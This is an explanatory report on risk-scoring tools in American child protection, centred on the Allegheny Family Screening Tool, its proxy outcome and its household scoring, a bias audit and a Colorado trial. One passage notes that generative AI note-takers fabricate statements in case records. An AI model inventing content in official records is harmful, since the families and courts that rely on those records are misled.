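# AI in Child Protection and Social Services: Uses, Failures and Lessons

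## What do child protection and welfare agencies decide, and where does software enter?

Child protection agencies receive reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate, whether to offer or impose help, and whether to ask a court to take a child from home. Welfare agencies pay benefits to people who qualify and reclaim money from people they believe did not. Both handle very large caseloads with limited staff and patchy records. Over the past decade, both have adopted statistical models, automated checks and, most recently, generative AI, which writes text. How much good or harm the software does depends heavily on when in a case staff use it and what the family or claimant knows by then.

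### From the hotline call to the courtroom

In the United States, states and counties run child protection. The federal government influences it by attaching conditions to grants, chiefly through the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act of 1974 (CAPTA). A case starts with a referral, which is a report to the agency that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. Most referrals come from people required by state law to report, such as teachers, doctors and police officers. *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), Child Welfare Monitor's critical commentary on the federal statistics, gives an estimate of 4.365 million referrals for fiscal year 2024, or 59.3 for every 1,000 children. The total is estimated because several states cannot provide the number of referrals they turn away.

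A hotline worker writes down what the caller alleges. The agency then screens the referral, deciding whether to investigate it (screen it in) or not (screen it out). *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the routine in one county. Each weekday morning, teams of about six social workers, led by a supervisor, review the referrals received since their last meeting. One member looks up records while another types notes into a shared document. The team has the caller's account, the family's history with the agency and any contact with the criminal courts, and has only minutes to decide. These teams screen in about 30 percent of referrals. The national share was 47.1 percent in 2024, down from 57.6 percent in 2017.

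In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, fewer people make the decision. State law requires an investigation of every allegation that meets the statutory definition of abuse, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). For the remaining allegations, which mostly concern neglect, a single screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor must approve the recommendation. Screeners do not learn what later happens to the families, whether or not they were investigated, so they have little chance to improve their decisions.

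Nobody has told the family anything yet. If the team screens the referral out, the agency may offer a voluntary visit or pass the matter to the police. Otherwise it doesn't contact the family, and many families never find out that someone reported them. The referral can still count against them. In the western county studied in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), state law makes two screened-out referrals within twelve months one of the grounds for putting the next one before a screening team.

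Once staff screen a referral in, a caseworker visits within hours or days, depending on how serious the allegation is. The caseworker talks to the parents, to teachers and doctors, and to the child, sometimes alone. The family first hears of the case at this stage. CAPTA (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*) requires the agency to tell the person under investigation what the allegations are at the first contact, while protecting whoever made the report. Federal guidance in the Child Welfare Policy Manual, *CAPTA, Assurances and Requirements, Notification of Allegations*, applies this duty however the contact takes place. The duty also applies in an "alternative response", a gentler track for lower-risk cases in which no one decides whether maltreatment happened.

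At the end of a full investigation, the caseworker decides whether to substantiate the allegation. States set their own standard of proof for this finding, and New York recently raised its standard from "some credible evidence" to "a fair preponderance of the evidence". In 2024, states found 532,228 children to be victims, 15.8 percent of those they investigated or assessed. In Minnesota, the parent learns of the finding by letter, according to LawHelpMN's legal-aid guide *Child Protection (CPS)*. A substantiated finding can put the parent's name on a state registry that employers check when hiring for jobs with children, and CAPTA requires states to let the parent appeal the finding.

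The agency may then offer services such as drug treatment, parenting classes or help with housing. These are often formally voluntary, but the agency can ask a court to order them if a parent it considers a moderate or high risk refuses (Children's Bureau, *How the Child Welfare System Works*, 2020). Such parents therefore negotiate with the agency under the threat of a court order.

Removal, which means taking a child from home into foster or other care, usually requires a court order, though in an emergency a judge can issue one before the parents know about it. In Texas, a judge can order removal before any hearing with the parents present, based on a sworn affidavit from a caseworker at DFPS, the state's child protection department. According to the *Preliminary Protective Hearing Benchcard*, a checklist for judges, courts in most states must then hold a hearing within one to three working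 days, mainly to decide whether there is probable cause to keep the child away from home. This hearing is usually the first chance for parents and their lawyer to learn the agency's side of the story, according to the Massachusetts guide MassLegalHelp. A fuller hearing on the evidence comes later, and within twelve months the court must settle a plan for where the child will live. For most children in foster care, the plan is to return home. Since the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), states have needed "clear and convincing" evidence to end a parent's rights permanently.

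At screening, the state needs the least proof and the family knows the least, and both increase with each later stage.

### From the benefit claim to the appeal

Fewer people handle a benefit claim. The applicant declares income, household and housing costs, and an official or a rule-based program works out the entitlement. Payments then start, often based on an estimate, because wages and households change during the year. Later the agency checks what it paid against tax records, employers' returns and other databases.

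A mismatch at this point can mean fraud, an honest mistake, an agency error, or two databases that measure income over different periods, and somebody has to work out which. If the agency concludes that it overpaid, it raises a debt, writes to the claimant, and recovers the money by instalments or by cutting future payments. The claimant can usually ask for an internal review and then go to an independent tribunal or court, though schemes differ on whether recovery stops in the meantime. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme both arose in the steps from checking to recovery.

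Unlike the screened-out family, the claimant eventually gets a letter, but it may arrive years after the payments, when the claimant no longer has the payslips needed to answer it.

The US Supreme Court has used the same test to decide what procedure the state owes people when it cuts off their benefits and when it ends their parental rights. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required a hearing before an agency cut off welfare payments. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, then set out the test, which weighs three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and the government's interest in keeping the existing procedure. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Court applied it to decide how sure a judge must be before ending a parent's rights.

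### The three kinds of system

Risk scores rank families, and the older kind is a checklist. The most common one in American child protection, Structured Decision Making, adds and deducts points for attributes that a worker enters. Haim and Vaithianathan note that agencies use the same weights across states and counties, typically without validating them locally. Kentucky's intake staff use a version that generates an automated screening recommendation. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* lists the failure to link repeated reports among the common critiques of the state's intake process.

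A predictive risk model is a statistical model that mainly links old records and estimates from them how likely a later event is for a child or family. Staff see the estimate as a risk score, commonly from 1 to 20. Allegheny County put the first automated model into child protection screening in 2016. The models in the two county studies by Grimon and Mills and by Haim and Vaithianathan leave out the facts of the current call. This makes them less dependent on a screener's impressions, but as Haim and Vaithianathan point out, it also means the score does not show whether the conduct now alleged meets the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. Staff have to consider the score and the allegation together themselves. Whether they do so well is a question about human review, which is a staff member's examination of an output before it takes effect, with the power to reject it.

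Welfare agencies use automated systems to flag suspected fraud or raise debts. An official still has to decide what to do about a flagged claim, but a system that calculates a debt and posts the letter has already made the decision, unless someone stops the letter.

Agencies use generative AI to write records. An AI note-taker transcribes a conversation, such as one during a home visit, and drafts the case note or summary. These tools are spreading through social work, mostly because paperwork takes up so much of the working day. They are used later than risk scores, once a caseworker is talking to the family. Their characteristic fault is fabrication, which means producing a statement that nothing in the source supports. A case note can end up in an affidavit, and it becomes part of the history that the next screener reads.

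### What a model predicts, and how it goes wrong

Agencies want to prevent harm to children, but nobody records harm reliably. A model has to learn from recorded events, so its designers pick a proxy outcome, an event that stands in for harm. The tool that Grimon and Mills tested predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. If nobody reports a toddler's bruises, the toddler stays at home and is recorded as a child to whom nothing happened. The data can also be wrong in the other direction, because a child removed by an over-cautious caseworker counts as a high-risk case.

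Substantiated findings would also be an unreliable proxy. In 2024, Maine's rate of child victims was 15.4 per 1,000 and New Jersey's was 1.2. Child Welfare Monitor argues convincingly that policy and practice must account for much of this gap. It also cites research in which a referral predicted later referrals and children's development almost as well as a substantiated referral did.

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the predicted event happens. If 50 of 1,000 referred children will later be removed, the base rate is 5 percent. Suppose a model flags 40 of those 50 children and 95 of the other 950. The 95 are false positives, flagged cases in which the event does not happen. The 10 it missed are false negatives, unflagged cases in which the event does happen. The model catches 80 percent of the removals and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other children, but only 40 of its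 135 flags, about 30 percent, are right. With the same error rates, a larger share of flags is wrong when the event is rarer. If the base rate were 15.8 percent, the share of investigated children with a substantiated finding, about 60 percent of the model's flags would be right.

These counts also depend on the proxy. Rittenhouse and colleagues, for instance, define false positives and false negatives by whether a child is later removed from home. If staff investigate a flagged family, the services work and the child stays at home, the case counts as a false positive, even though the flag may have led to the outcome the agency wanted.

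People screening without a model make both errors too. Grimon and Mills calculate from California investigations between 2014 and 2019 that most first-time confirmed victims had been the subject of an earlier referral that nobody investigated. Some of those earlier decisions were probably right at the time, since a referral does not show that harm had already begun, but the figure is not good evidence that unaided screening works well. Rittenhouse and colleagues also cite a national estimate that Black children in the United States are 88 percent more likely than White children to go through an investigation. This disparity, meaning a difference in how often a decision affects each group, can shrink or grow once researchers adjust for risk.

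### What it takes to contest an output

A person affected by any of these systems needs five things to contest its output. They need notice that the output exists and that staff used it, reasons specific enough to answer, and access to the evidence behind those reasons, including the records fed into the model. They also need a reviewer with no stake in the original decision. Finally, if they win, the correction must take effect in both the decision and the data used for later decisions.

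*CAPTA, Assurances and Requirements, Appeals*, a section of the federal Child Welfare Policy Manual, requires that anyone the agency officially finds to have abused or neglected a child receive written notice of the right to appeal and an opportunity for due process. Whoever hears the appeal must have had no part in any other stage of the case and must have the authority to overturn the finding.

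All of this applies to the finding, however, not to the risk score that comes before it. A parent can win the appeal without anyone reviewing the score that helped prompt the caseworker's visit. The fifth element is weak even for findings. CAPTA requires states to remove unsubstantiated reports from records that employers or the public can see, but it expressly lets agencies keep them in casework files for future risk assessment. An allegation that an investigation failed to support can therefore affect how staff judge a later one.

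### Why child protection is a hard case

In *Santosky*, the Supreme Court described how weak a position parents start from. Those who face losing their children are often poor, uneducated or members of minority groups. The agency has no fixed limit on what it may spend on a case, and its own caseworkers both investigate the family and testify against the parents. If the agency loses, it can gather more evidence and try again. The year before *Santosky*, the Court had held by five votes to four that the Constitution does not guarantee a poor parent a lawyer in every such case, although 33 states and the District of Columbia then provided one by statute.

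Children often cannot say what happened to them. One of the Santosky children was three days old when the county placed him in foster care. CAPTA gives a child a representative, called a guardian ad litem, but only in cases that reach court, and most never do. At screening, no one represents the child or the parent.

An agency can miss a case of abuse or investigate a family needlessly. A missed case can end in a child's death. *Child Abuse in the United States*, a factsheet from the training centre NCJTC, gives the federal estimate of 1,770 deaths from abuse and neglect in 2024, though Child Welfare Monitor considers the state counts behind it too flawed to show a trend. A needless investigation is burdensome and often stigmatising, and about 37 percent of American children go through an investigation, needed or not, before they grow up. Haim and Vaithianathan say this puts the agency in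 a double-bind, and they expect it to lean towards investigating too much because a death brings publicity and political pressure, while an unnecessary visit rarely does.

The Court reasoned that the standard of proof for ending a parent's rights should favour the parents, because wrongly refusing leaves the child in "an uneasy status quo", while wrongly agreeing destroys a family. But that argument concerned children who had already been in care for more than a year. At screening, the child is normally still at home, and a wrong decision not to act may allow abuse to continue.

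## How does the Allegheny Family Screening Tool score a family?

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which referrals to investigate. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, then at Auckland University of Technology, built the predictive risk model from the county's records. The design, the software and two outside evaluations cost about $1.19 million, according to *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) from the county's Department of Human Services (DHS), which runs child protection. DHS has published its methods at length and later gave critics the model's weights and the data behind them, so outsiders can check many of its claims.

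### Which referrals get a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate child protective services (CPS) referrals, which allege abuse or severe neglect. An investigation must begin within 24 hours. General protective services (GPS) referrals are made when there is a risk of harm (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) and may concern a parent's drug use, an unsafe home or truancy. The county built the tool for GPS referrals, the only ones that staff can screen out. In 2017, the county received 15,768 referrals, of which 11,751 were GPS referrals.

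To run the tool, a screener enters everyone connected with the referral, including the children, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and other adults at the address. The software looks them up in the county's data warehouse and calculates a score for every child, whether or not the caller named that child as a victim. If the county has only basic details, such as age and address, for everyone entered, the tool gives no score. This happened with about one in ten referrals in April 2017.

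### The records behind the score

The data warehouse links records from 21 sources, including child protection files, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and county jail bookings. Screeners could search it before 2016, and the county required them to review what they found. But they used it unevenly, according to the developers' first technical report, reprinted in Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). A screener might consider a father's recent trouble with the law in one referral and ignore the same fact in another, whereas a model weighs the same record the same way every time.

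The developers turned these records into more than 800 variables. For each person, they counted events such as referrals over the previous 90, 180, 365 and 548 days and recorded whether the person had ever appeared in a given system, such as the jail's. Version 2, which the county launched in December 2018, gave weight to 126 variables. These included the child's age, earlier referrals, the months a parent had spent in the county jail, the mother's education, whether Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) paid for the birth, and whether the hotline took the call in the morning. The county publishes the list of variables and supplies the weights on request.

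Version 2 also used the category of the current allegation. Version 1 had left this out because the developers wanted the score to reflect long-term risk and the screener to judge the call itself. Screening staff asked for the change, and DHS agreed because it gave the staff more confidence in the score.

The lookup can miss part of a person's history if the warehouse holds that person under two identity numbers. For some Version 1 variables, the tool searched the tables where records are finally stored, but at the time of screening the data were still in temporary tables. A technical fault also showed screeners some wrong scores during the first year.

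### How the developers chose the weights

Version 1 ran until November 2018 and consisted of two models. One estimated the chance that a court would remove the child within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would refer the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The developers worked from 76,964 records of referrals made between April 2010 and April 2014, with one record for each child in each referral.

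Their first report calls the method probit regression, and later county papers call it logistic regression. The two work in almost the same way. In the logistic form, the model multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is a variable (such as the number of referrals in the past year), each b is its weight, and p is the estimated probability.

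The developers first dropped any variable with a t-ratio below 1.6. The t-ratio measures how clearly a variable's weight differs from zero. They then refitted the model on 50 random samples and kept only variables with a t-ratio above 2.2, which left 112 across the two models. In footnotes, they called the first cut-off "rather arbitrary" and said they chose the second by trial and error. They also warned against reading the weights as causes, because many variables overlap and a strong predictor may drop out when a similar one is already in the model.

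Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, give three reasons why Version 2 kept only the removal model. High repeat-referral scores could come from custody disputes in which relatives repeatedly phone the hotline. Black children are most over-represented at the referral stage. The repeat-referral scores also did not help to predict injuries.

The developers trained Version 2 on 32,224 records from investigated referrals and tested it on another 13,577. They used LASSO, a kind of regression that chooses weights to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …). The penalty sets the weights of weak predictors to exactly zero, leaving 126 of the 451 candidate variables in the model. Two methods that combine hundreds of decision trees predicted removal about equally well, but the developers thought the county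 would find them harder to debug.

One measure of the tool's accuracy is the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that a child whom a court later removed from home scored higher than a child who was not removed. For Version 2 it was about 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. It was 74 percent for Black children and 77 percent for other children. The county first published an AUC of about 77 percent for Version 1, but later corrected it to 70 percent because siblings were in both the training and test data.

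Version 1 of the model predicted foster care placement better than a simple rule the developers tested. The rule flagged every referral in which anyone had at least two referrals in the past year. It flagged 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of the children in them went into foster care within two years. When Version 1 flagged the same number of referrals, 27 percent of the children in them did.

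### From a probability to a default

The tool converts each child's predicted probability of removal into a score from 1 to 20 by ranking it against past referrals. Each score covers five percent of the records in the developers' reference data, so a child who scores 20 has a predicted probability in the top five percent for children referred between 2010 and 2014. Because the score is a rank, staff cannot read the probability of removal from it. In the Version 2 test data, about 55 percent of the records that scored 20 ended in a removal within two years.

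Screeners see only the highest score of any child on the referral, and at either end of the scale the tool can show a label instead of a number. Allegheny County DHS said in April 2024 that a referral falls under the "high-risk protocol" if the highest score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16. The case software then selects "screen in" by default. A supervisor can override this, but the rules published in 2019 require a written justification.

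The "low-risk protocol" sets the default to "screen out" (no investigation) if the highest score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. When the county introduced this default in late 2018, it covered only referrals with scores below 11 and children aged 12 or over, about 4 percent of all referrals. Referrals that meet neither rule have no default.

The high-risk protocol covered about 24 percent of referrals when the county launched Version 2. In the test data, a court later removed a child in a little under half of the referrals the protocol flagged, and the protocol flagged just over half of all referrals followed by a removal. It therefore produces many false positives and many false negatives, even when measured by the outcome it was built to predict.

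Supervisors often override the tool. Under Version 1, the county called the highest score band "mandatory", yet staff investigated only 61 percent of the referrals in it, compared with 31 percent in the lowest band. DHS explained that many of the uninvestigated referrals in the top band concerned older children whose long records produced a high score, although staff did not see the allegations as abuse or neglect. Investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it cannot directly influence their decisions about whether to ask a court to remove a child.

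### Removal in place of harm

Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience harm within two years. On its analytics site, the department says the tool predicts foster care placement. Only the second description matches the outcome the developers trained the model to predict.

A removal enters the data only if someone reports the family, the agency investigates, a caseworker asks a court to act and a judge agrees. Anything that makes the agency more likely to step in, such as a long file or a neighbour who keeps calling, can raise the predicted probability even if the child is in no more danger. Vaithianathan and her co-authors called this a valid concern in the Version 2 report.

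They chose removal partly because the alternatives were worse. Deaths and near-deaths are unambiguous, but only 21 children in the data had died or nearly died more than 50 days after a referral, far too few to train a model. For GPS referrals, the county had no meaningful record of whether an allegation was substantiated. When the Associated Press (2017) asked about the choice, Erin Dalton, then a deputy director of DHS, replied that no perfect predictor existed.

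DHS also argued that removal is reasonably independent of the agency, because a judge decides and lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county. This is only partly convincing, because although a judge can refuse a removal, the agency chooses which families to bring to court and gathers much of the evidence.

The best defence of the proxy comes from hospital records, which child protection staff do not write. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues matched 47,305 children referred between 2010 and 2016 with visits to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. The rate of visits for any injury was 14.5 per 1,000 among children in the top 5 percent of risk and 4.9 among those in the bottom half. The rates were 2.0 and 0.2 for injuries linked to abuse, and 1.0 and 0.1 for suicide attempts and self-harm.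 The researchers found no association between the score and cancer, which they checked because it should have nothing to do with parenting.

This is good evidence that the model's scores reflect more than the agency's own habits. It is weaker evidence about any one family, since even in the high-risk group only two children in 1,000 had a recorded visit for an abuse-related injury. The study compared the two ends of the scale, while the county's default separates the top quarter of referrals from the rest. When Vaithianathan and colleagues made that second comparison for Version 2, the difference was much smaller. The odds of a later hospital visit for an abusive injury were 46 percent higher after a high-risk referral than after any other. The increase was 23 percent among Black children and 60 percent among other children, so a high score is a weaker sign of injury when the child is Black.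 Among children who were not Black, the odds of a cancer visit were also 68 percent higher after a high-risk referral, so some of the link with injuries in that group may reflect how ill the children were or how their families used the hospital.

The county also checked the score against deaths and near-deaths. Of the children involved in these events, 49 percent were in the top band of Version 1, but this count included children whose injury came before the referral or at the same time. Only 18 scored referrals came more than 50 days before the event, and half of those had a score of 15 or more.

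This evidence supports a narrower description of the score than the county's web page gives. The score ranks children by their chance of being removed from home if the county investigates, and groups of children who rank higher also suffer more injuries.

The original ethical case for the tool rested heavily on accuracy. Dare and Gambrill (2017), in *Ethical Analysis*, argued that screeners make these decisions with or without a model, so the tool should be compared with unaided staff, and that it would be hard to justify not using the most accurate instrument. The county commissioned their review before the launch and calls it independent, although both reviewers belonged to the consortium that won the contract to build the tool. DHS had supporting figures from before the launch, when staff screened out one in four of the children the model ranked as highest risk and investigated 48 percent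 of the lowest-risk cases, of which only 1 percent led to a removal. But these figures again measure success by removal, so they show that staff were poor at predicting removals, not how well they recognised danger.

Dare and Gambrill made their approval conditional on trained staff, continued monitoring and services that help families, and they warned the county not to use the tool as a chance to cut its child protection budget. Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) cited three hours of staff training, two commissioned evaluations and a policy that the score should never override a worker's clinical judgement. That policy is hard to reconcile with a default that supervisors must justify rejecting.

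### One score for a whole household

In 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) published an audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*. It argues that supposedly technical choices, such as the developers' "rather arbitrary" cut-off, are policy decisions that nobody debated. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* traces the ACLU's involvement to the Justice Department's concern about parents with disabilities.

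The county gave the auditors anonymised records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, much the same data the developers had used for Version 2. It also gave them the weights of several versions and three months of live data from early 2021. The auditors recalculated the results under different display rules and retrained the model without particular groups of predictors. They mostly tested the weights in use in July 2021, a slightly updated Version 2 that they call Version 2.1.

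Researchers first tested the rule that a household gets the score of its highest-scoring child. In their example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The referral names the five-year-old as the alleged victim. The screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" and cannot tell that this child's own score is among the lowest possible.

The rule also widens the racial gap. When the auditors scored children separately, similar shares of Black and other families received nearly every score. Under the household rule, 33 percent of Black households came under the high-risk protocol, compared with 20 percent of other households. The auditors, like the county, counted a household as Black if the records listed at least one member as Black. Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children, so household size does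 not explain the gap.

The developers scored every child because frontline staff told them that they had to assess all the children anyway, and that the choice of which child to record as the victim was somewhat arbitrary. This is sensible, but it does not explain why the screener should see only the highest score when the county could show all three scores.

The auditors also found that the developers had measured accuracy for individual children, although staff use the tool on whole households. When the auditors measured accuracy by household, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial differences.

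Scoring a household means using the records of people whom nobody has accused of anything. Dare and Gambrill saw this problem in 2017 and asked for protocols on the use of information about people who were not the main concern of the call. They thought a referral gave the county some grounds to look, which it would not have if it scored every child at birth. DHS replied that it already had the right to use these records and did not consider consent or privacy a concern. The county may therefore look at the records, but its reply leaves open how much another adult's time in jail should count against the parents. The model always counts it, whereas a screener might have decided that it was irrelevant.

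### Justice and mental health records

According to the county's documents, the tool does not use race as an input, although HRDAG's summary lists it as one. The developers tested race as a predictor, found that it added little accuracy and recommended leaving it out, which DHS did. But other predictors carry some of the same information. Even without race in the model, Black children made up 51 percent of Version 1's top band and 19 percent of its lowest. The developers named criminal justice history as a likely reason and advised the county to keep monitoring the gap.

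Juvenile probation illustrates the problem. In the audit data, 27 percent of referrals involving Black households included someone who had been on juvenile probation, compared with 9 percent of other referrals. When the auditors retrained the model without juvenile probation data, the AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with such a record who were in the high-risk group fell by more than 10 percent.

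The auditors found a similar pattern with behavioural health records, which cover mental health and addiction services. Version 2.1 used three such predictors, including whether the alleged perpetrator had any history in the county's database. Among people who matched on every other predictor, those with this history scored up to three points higher. Three points can raise a child's score from 15, which triggers no default, to 18, which triggers an investigation by default. Removing the behavioural health data lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. The database covers public services, so a parent who pays a private therapist probably doesn't appear in it, while a poorer parent who uses public services for the same condition does.

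Dropping a predictor may change how the model ranks individual families quite a bit even if the AUC barely changes, because the remaining predictors overlap with it and supply much of the same information. But the auditors are right that accuracy cannot justify the county's choice of a model that counts a parent's use of mental health care if a model without it predicts removal equally well.

Dare and Gambrill considered the racial disparities in the data and judged them tolerable in this setting. They contrasted the tool with predictive policing, in which past stops of young Black men lead to more stops. In Allegheny County, they argued, a high score leads to a visit that can correct a mistaken prediction, and to help if the family needs it. This argument depends on families seeing an investigation as help. It also leaves out that an investigation is the usual first step towards a removal,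 which is the event the model predicts. If the county investigates more of the families with high scores, it may remove more of their children, and if the model were retrained on those records, the removals would count as evidence that its predictions were right. Versions 1 and 2 avoided this feedback loop because the developers trained them on outcomes from before the tool's launch.

### Predictors a family cannot shed

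Some predictors record whether a person has ever been in a system, such as the county jail, however long ago. The jail predictor counts anyone who has been held there, whatever the charge and whether or not they were convicted. In the audit data, 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of other households included such a person. A referral that names more people is more likely to include someone with a record of this kind, and under the household rule the tool then gives everyone the highest resulting score.

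Among referrals that named five or more people, the auditors found that the high-risk protocol would have covered 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of other households. Retraining the model without the "ever-in" predictors reduced this gap from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, and the AUC again fell from 0.739 to 0.737. The county could therefore drop these predictors with almost no loss of accuracy, but most of the gap would remain.

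The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. DHS had answered some of the same criticisms in 2019. It pointed out that a score is not permanent, because the tool calculates a new one from current data for each referral. State law also requires the county to erase reports after about 16 months if an investigation did not support them, and after at least five years if it did. Using services does not always count against a family, either. In Version 1, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, which undercuts the auditors' claim that a parent who was ever eligible for benefits always looks riskier. The county's answer does not apply to the jail predictor, which never expires. A right to correct mistakes would not help either, since the record of a short jail stay 15 years ago may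 be accurate.

The county was using Version 3 by the time the audit appeared. The auditors had that version's weights but not its training data. They reported that it again used diagnoses of mental and behavioural disorders, most of which had been dropped in Version 2 because the county had changed how it classified them. The county labels the versions differently from the auditors, since its April 2024 paper describes scores from as early as July 2019 as Version 3. The county's current web page gives no version number, and Version 3 is the latest that either the county or the auditors have named.

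## Do risk scores make child protection screening safer and fairer?

Even a model that predicts removals well helps only if seeing its scores leads staff to make better decisions than they otherwise would. The best evidence on safety is a randomised trial in a Colorado county, where children had fewer injuries when screening teams could see a score. The largest study on fairness found that Allegheny County's tool narrowed the gap between Black and White families by less than half. Both results favour the tools, but people who built the tools were involved in both studies, and the injury result comes from a single county.

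### Fewer injuries in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran their trial from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. The tool resembled Allegheny's and came from the same developer, Rhema Vaithianathan's team. Software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when it first appeared on a referral, and the household stayed in that group if someone reported it again. For households in the score group, screening teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for every child. For the comparison group, they saw no score and decided as they always had. Staff were free to ignore the score, and a high score did not trigger a default decision. Their notes record the score in at least 73 percent of the discussions where it was available.

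The trial included 4,681 children. To measure harm, the researchers linked them to statewide records of hospital admissions and emergency-room visits. They limited this analysis to the 3,431 children referred in the first year, so that each child had at least seven months in which an injury could appear in the records.

Children in the score group averaged 0.15 hospital visits for injury, 29 percent fewer than the 0.21 average in the comparison group. The teams investigated about the same share of referrals in both groups, so this result did not require more investigations.

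This is a large effect for displaying a score, and the estimate is imprecise. The standard error is 0.024 visits, so the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) runs from a 6 percent fall to a 51 percent fall. The researchers also combined five kinds of hospital visit into a "harm index", which was 0.061 standard deviations lower in the score group. With a standard error of 0.030, that difference is barely statistically significant. Visits that hospitals coded as maltreatment barely differed between the groups, but they were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a real change.

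The clearest difference was among the children who came to the most harm. About 1.6 percent of the comparison group fell into the worst 1 percent of the whole sample, compared with about 0.5 percent of the score group, a difference of roughly 20 children. Grimon and Mills estimate that this avoided $5 million in lifetime costs, while the tool cost about $280,000 to build and run for two years. Their estimate assumes that each of the 20 would otherwise have been a victim of maltreatment, which nobody can confirm from hospital visits alone.

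Hospital visits for cancer and COVID-19 did not fall in the score group, nor did the total number of children going to hospital. This is evidence against the possibility that injuries only appeared to fall because parents avoided hospitals for fear of another report. The researchers registered their outcomes in advance, but not their decision to use only the first year's referrals. The main results hold when they include the rest.

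### How a score helped without deciding

The teams that could see scores did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, but they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they screened out later had a harm index 0.074 standard deviations lower than those screened out without a score, though this result was borderline and could be due to chance. Among the children they screened in, investigators found an existing injury in about 11 percent, versus 6 percent in the comparison group.

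Grimon and Mills propose that because the score summed up the family's history, teams could spend more of their few minutes on the new allegation, which the score left out. Notes from the score group were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The gains were concentrated in complicated referrals, including those where the notes contained words like "unclear". These findings fit the explanation, but the researchers picked these groups of words to match their theory, after two more open-ended analyses of the notes had found no pattern.

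*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that staff disregarded mid-range scores. This too suggests that staff make few decisions on the score alone.

The prediction may not have been necessary. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they cannot rule out that seeing any score simply reminds a team to look at the family's history. If so, a screen that lists every child, shows who has custody and notes what has changed since the last referral might work as well, without ranking anyone. The trial did not test such a screen, so it shows that adding a score helped, but not that a predictive model was the best thing to add.

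It also gives little support for making high scores binding. Once teams could see the scores, the top-scoring children they screened out did not come to much more harm than other screened-out children. Requiring an investigation for every score of 20 would have raised the county's investigations by a fifth, and the researchers expect the gain would have been modest. They also simulated a rule that investigated only the highest scores, with no human judgement. It would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than staff did without the tool.

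The trial provides much weaker evidence on race, because county records identified only 170 of the children, or 3.6 percent, as Black. Among children with below-median scores, teams that did not see the scores screened in Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. When teams saw the scores, the two rates were similar. Some of the groups in this comparison contained as few as 23 Black children, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size. Across all Black children, showing teams the scores roughly halved the gap in investigations, but this change was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The researchers saw no sign that low-scoring Black children came to more harm when teams investigated fewer of them, but the trial included too few children to rule this out.

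### A narrower racial gap in Allegheny County

About half of Allegheny County's referrals involve a Black child, which makes it a far better place to study disparities. But the county introduced its tool for everyone at once, so researchers have to compare the years before and after August 2016.

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screening decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. These are the mostly neglect-related referrals that staff may screen out. They counted a referral as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as White if it named a White child and no Black child. Before the tool, staff screened in Black referrals 10.9 percentage points more often than White ones. The gap then fell by 3.3 points, to about 7.6. Some of the original gap reflected differences in the allegations, the children's ages and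 the families' histories. Among referrals that were similar in these ways and had the same score, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3.

The narrowing of the gap counts as an effect of the tool only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. The researchers found no consistent trend in the earlier years, which supports that assumption. In their year-by-year estimates, however, the overall gap dropped sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened again. The improvement lasted only among referrals that scored 18 to 20, where the gap shrank from 9.2 points to about 3.2.

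The high-risk default is the likely reason. Before the tool, a screener could screen in a Black family and screen out a White family with much the same history. Under the default, both families start at "screen in". The default therefore seems to account for most of the gain in equal treatment in Allegheny County, although it would have done little more to prevent injuries in Colorado. These findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes, but an agency choosing between a default and a purely advisory score may have to decide whether it cares more about preventing injuries or treating families equally.

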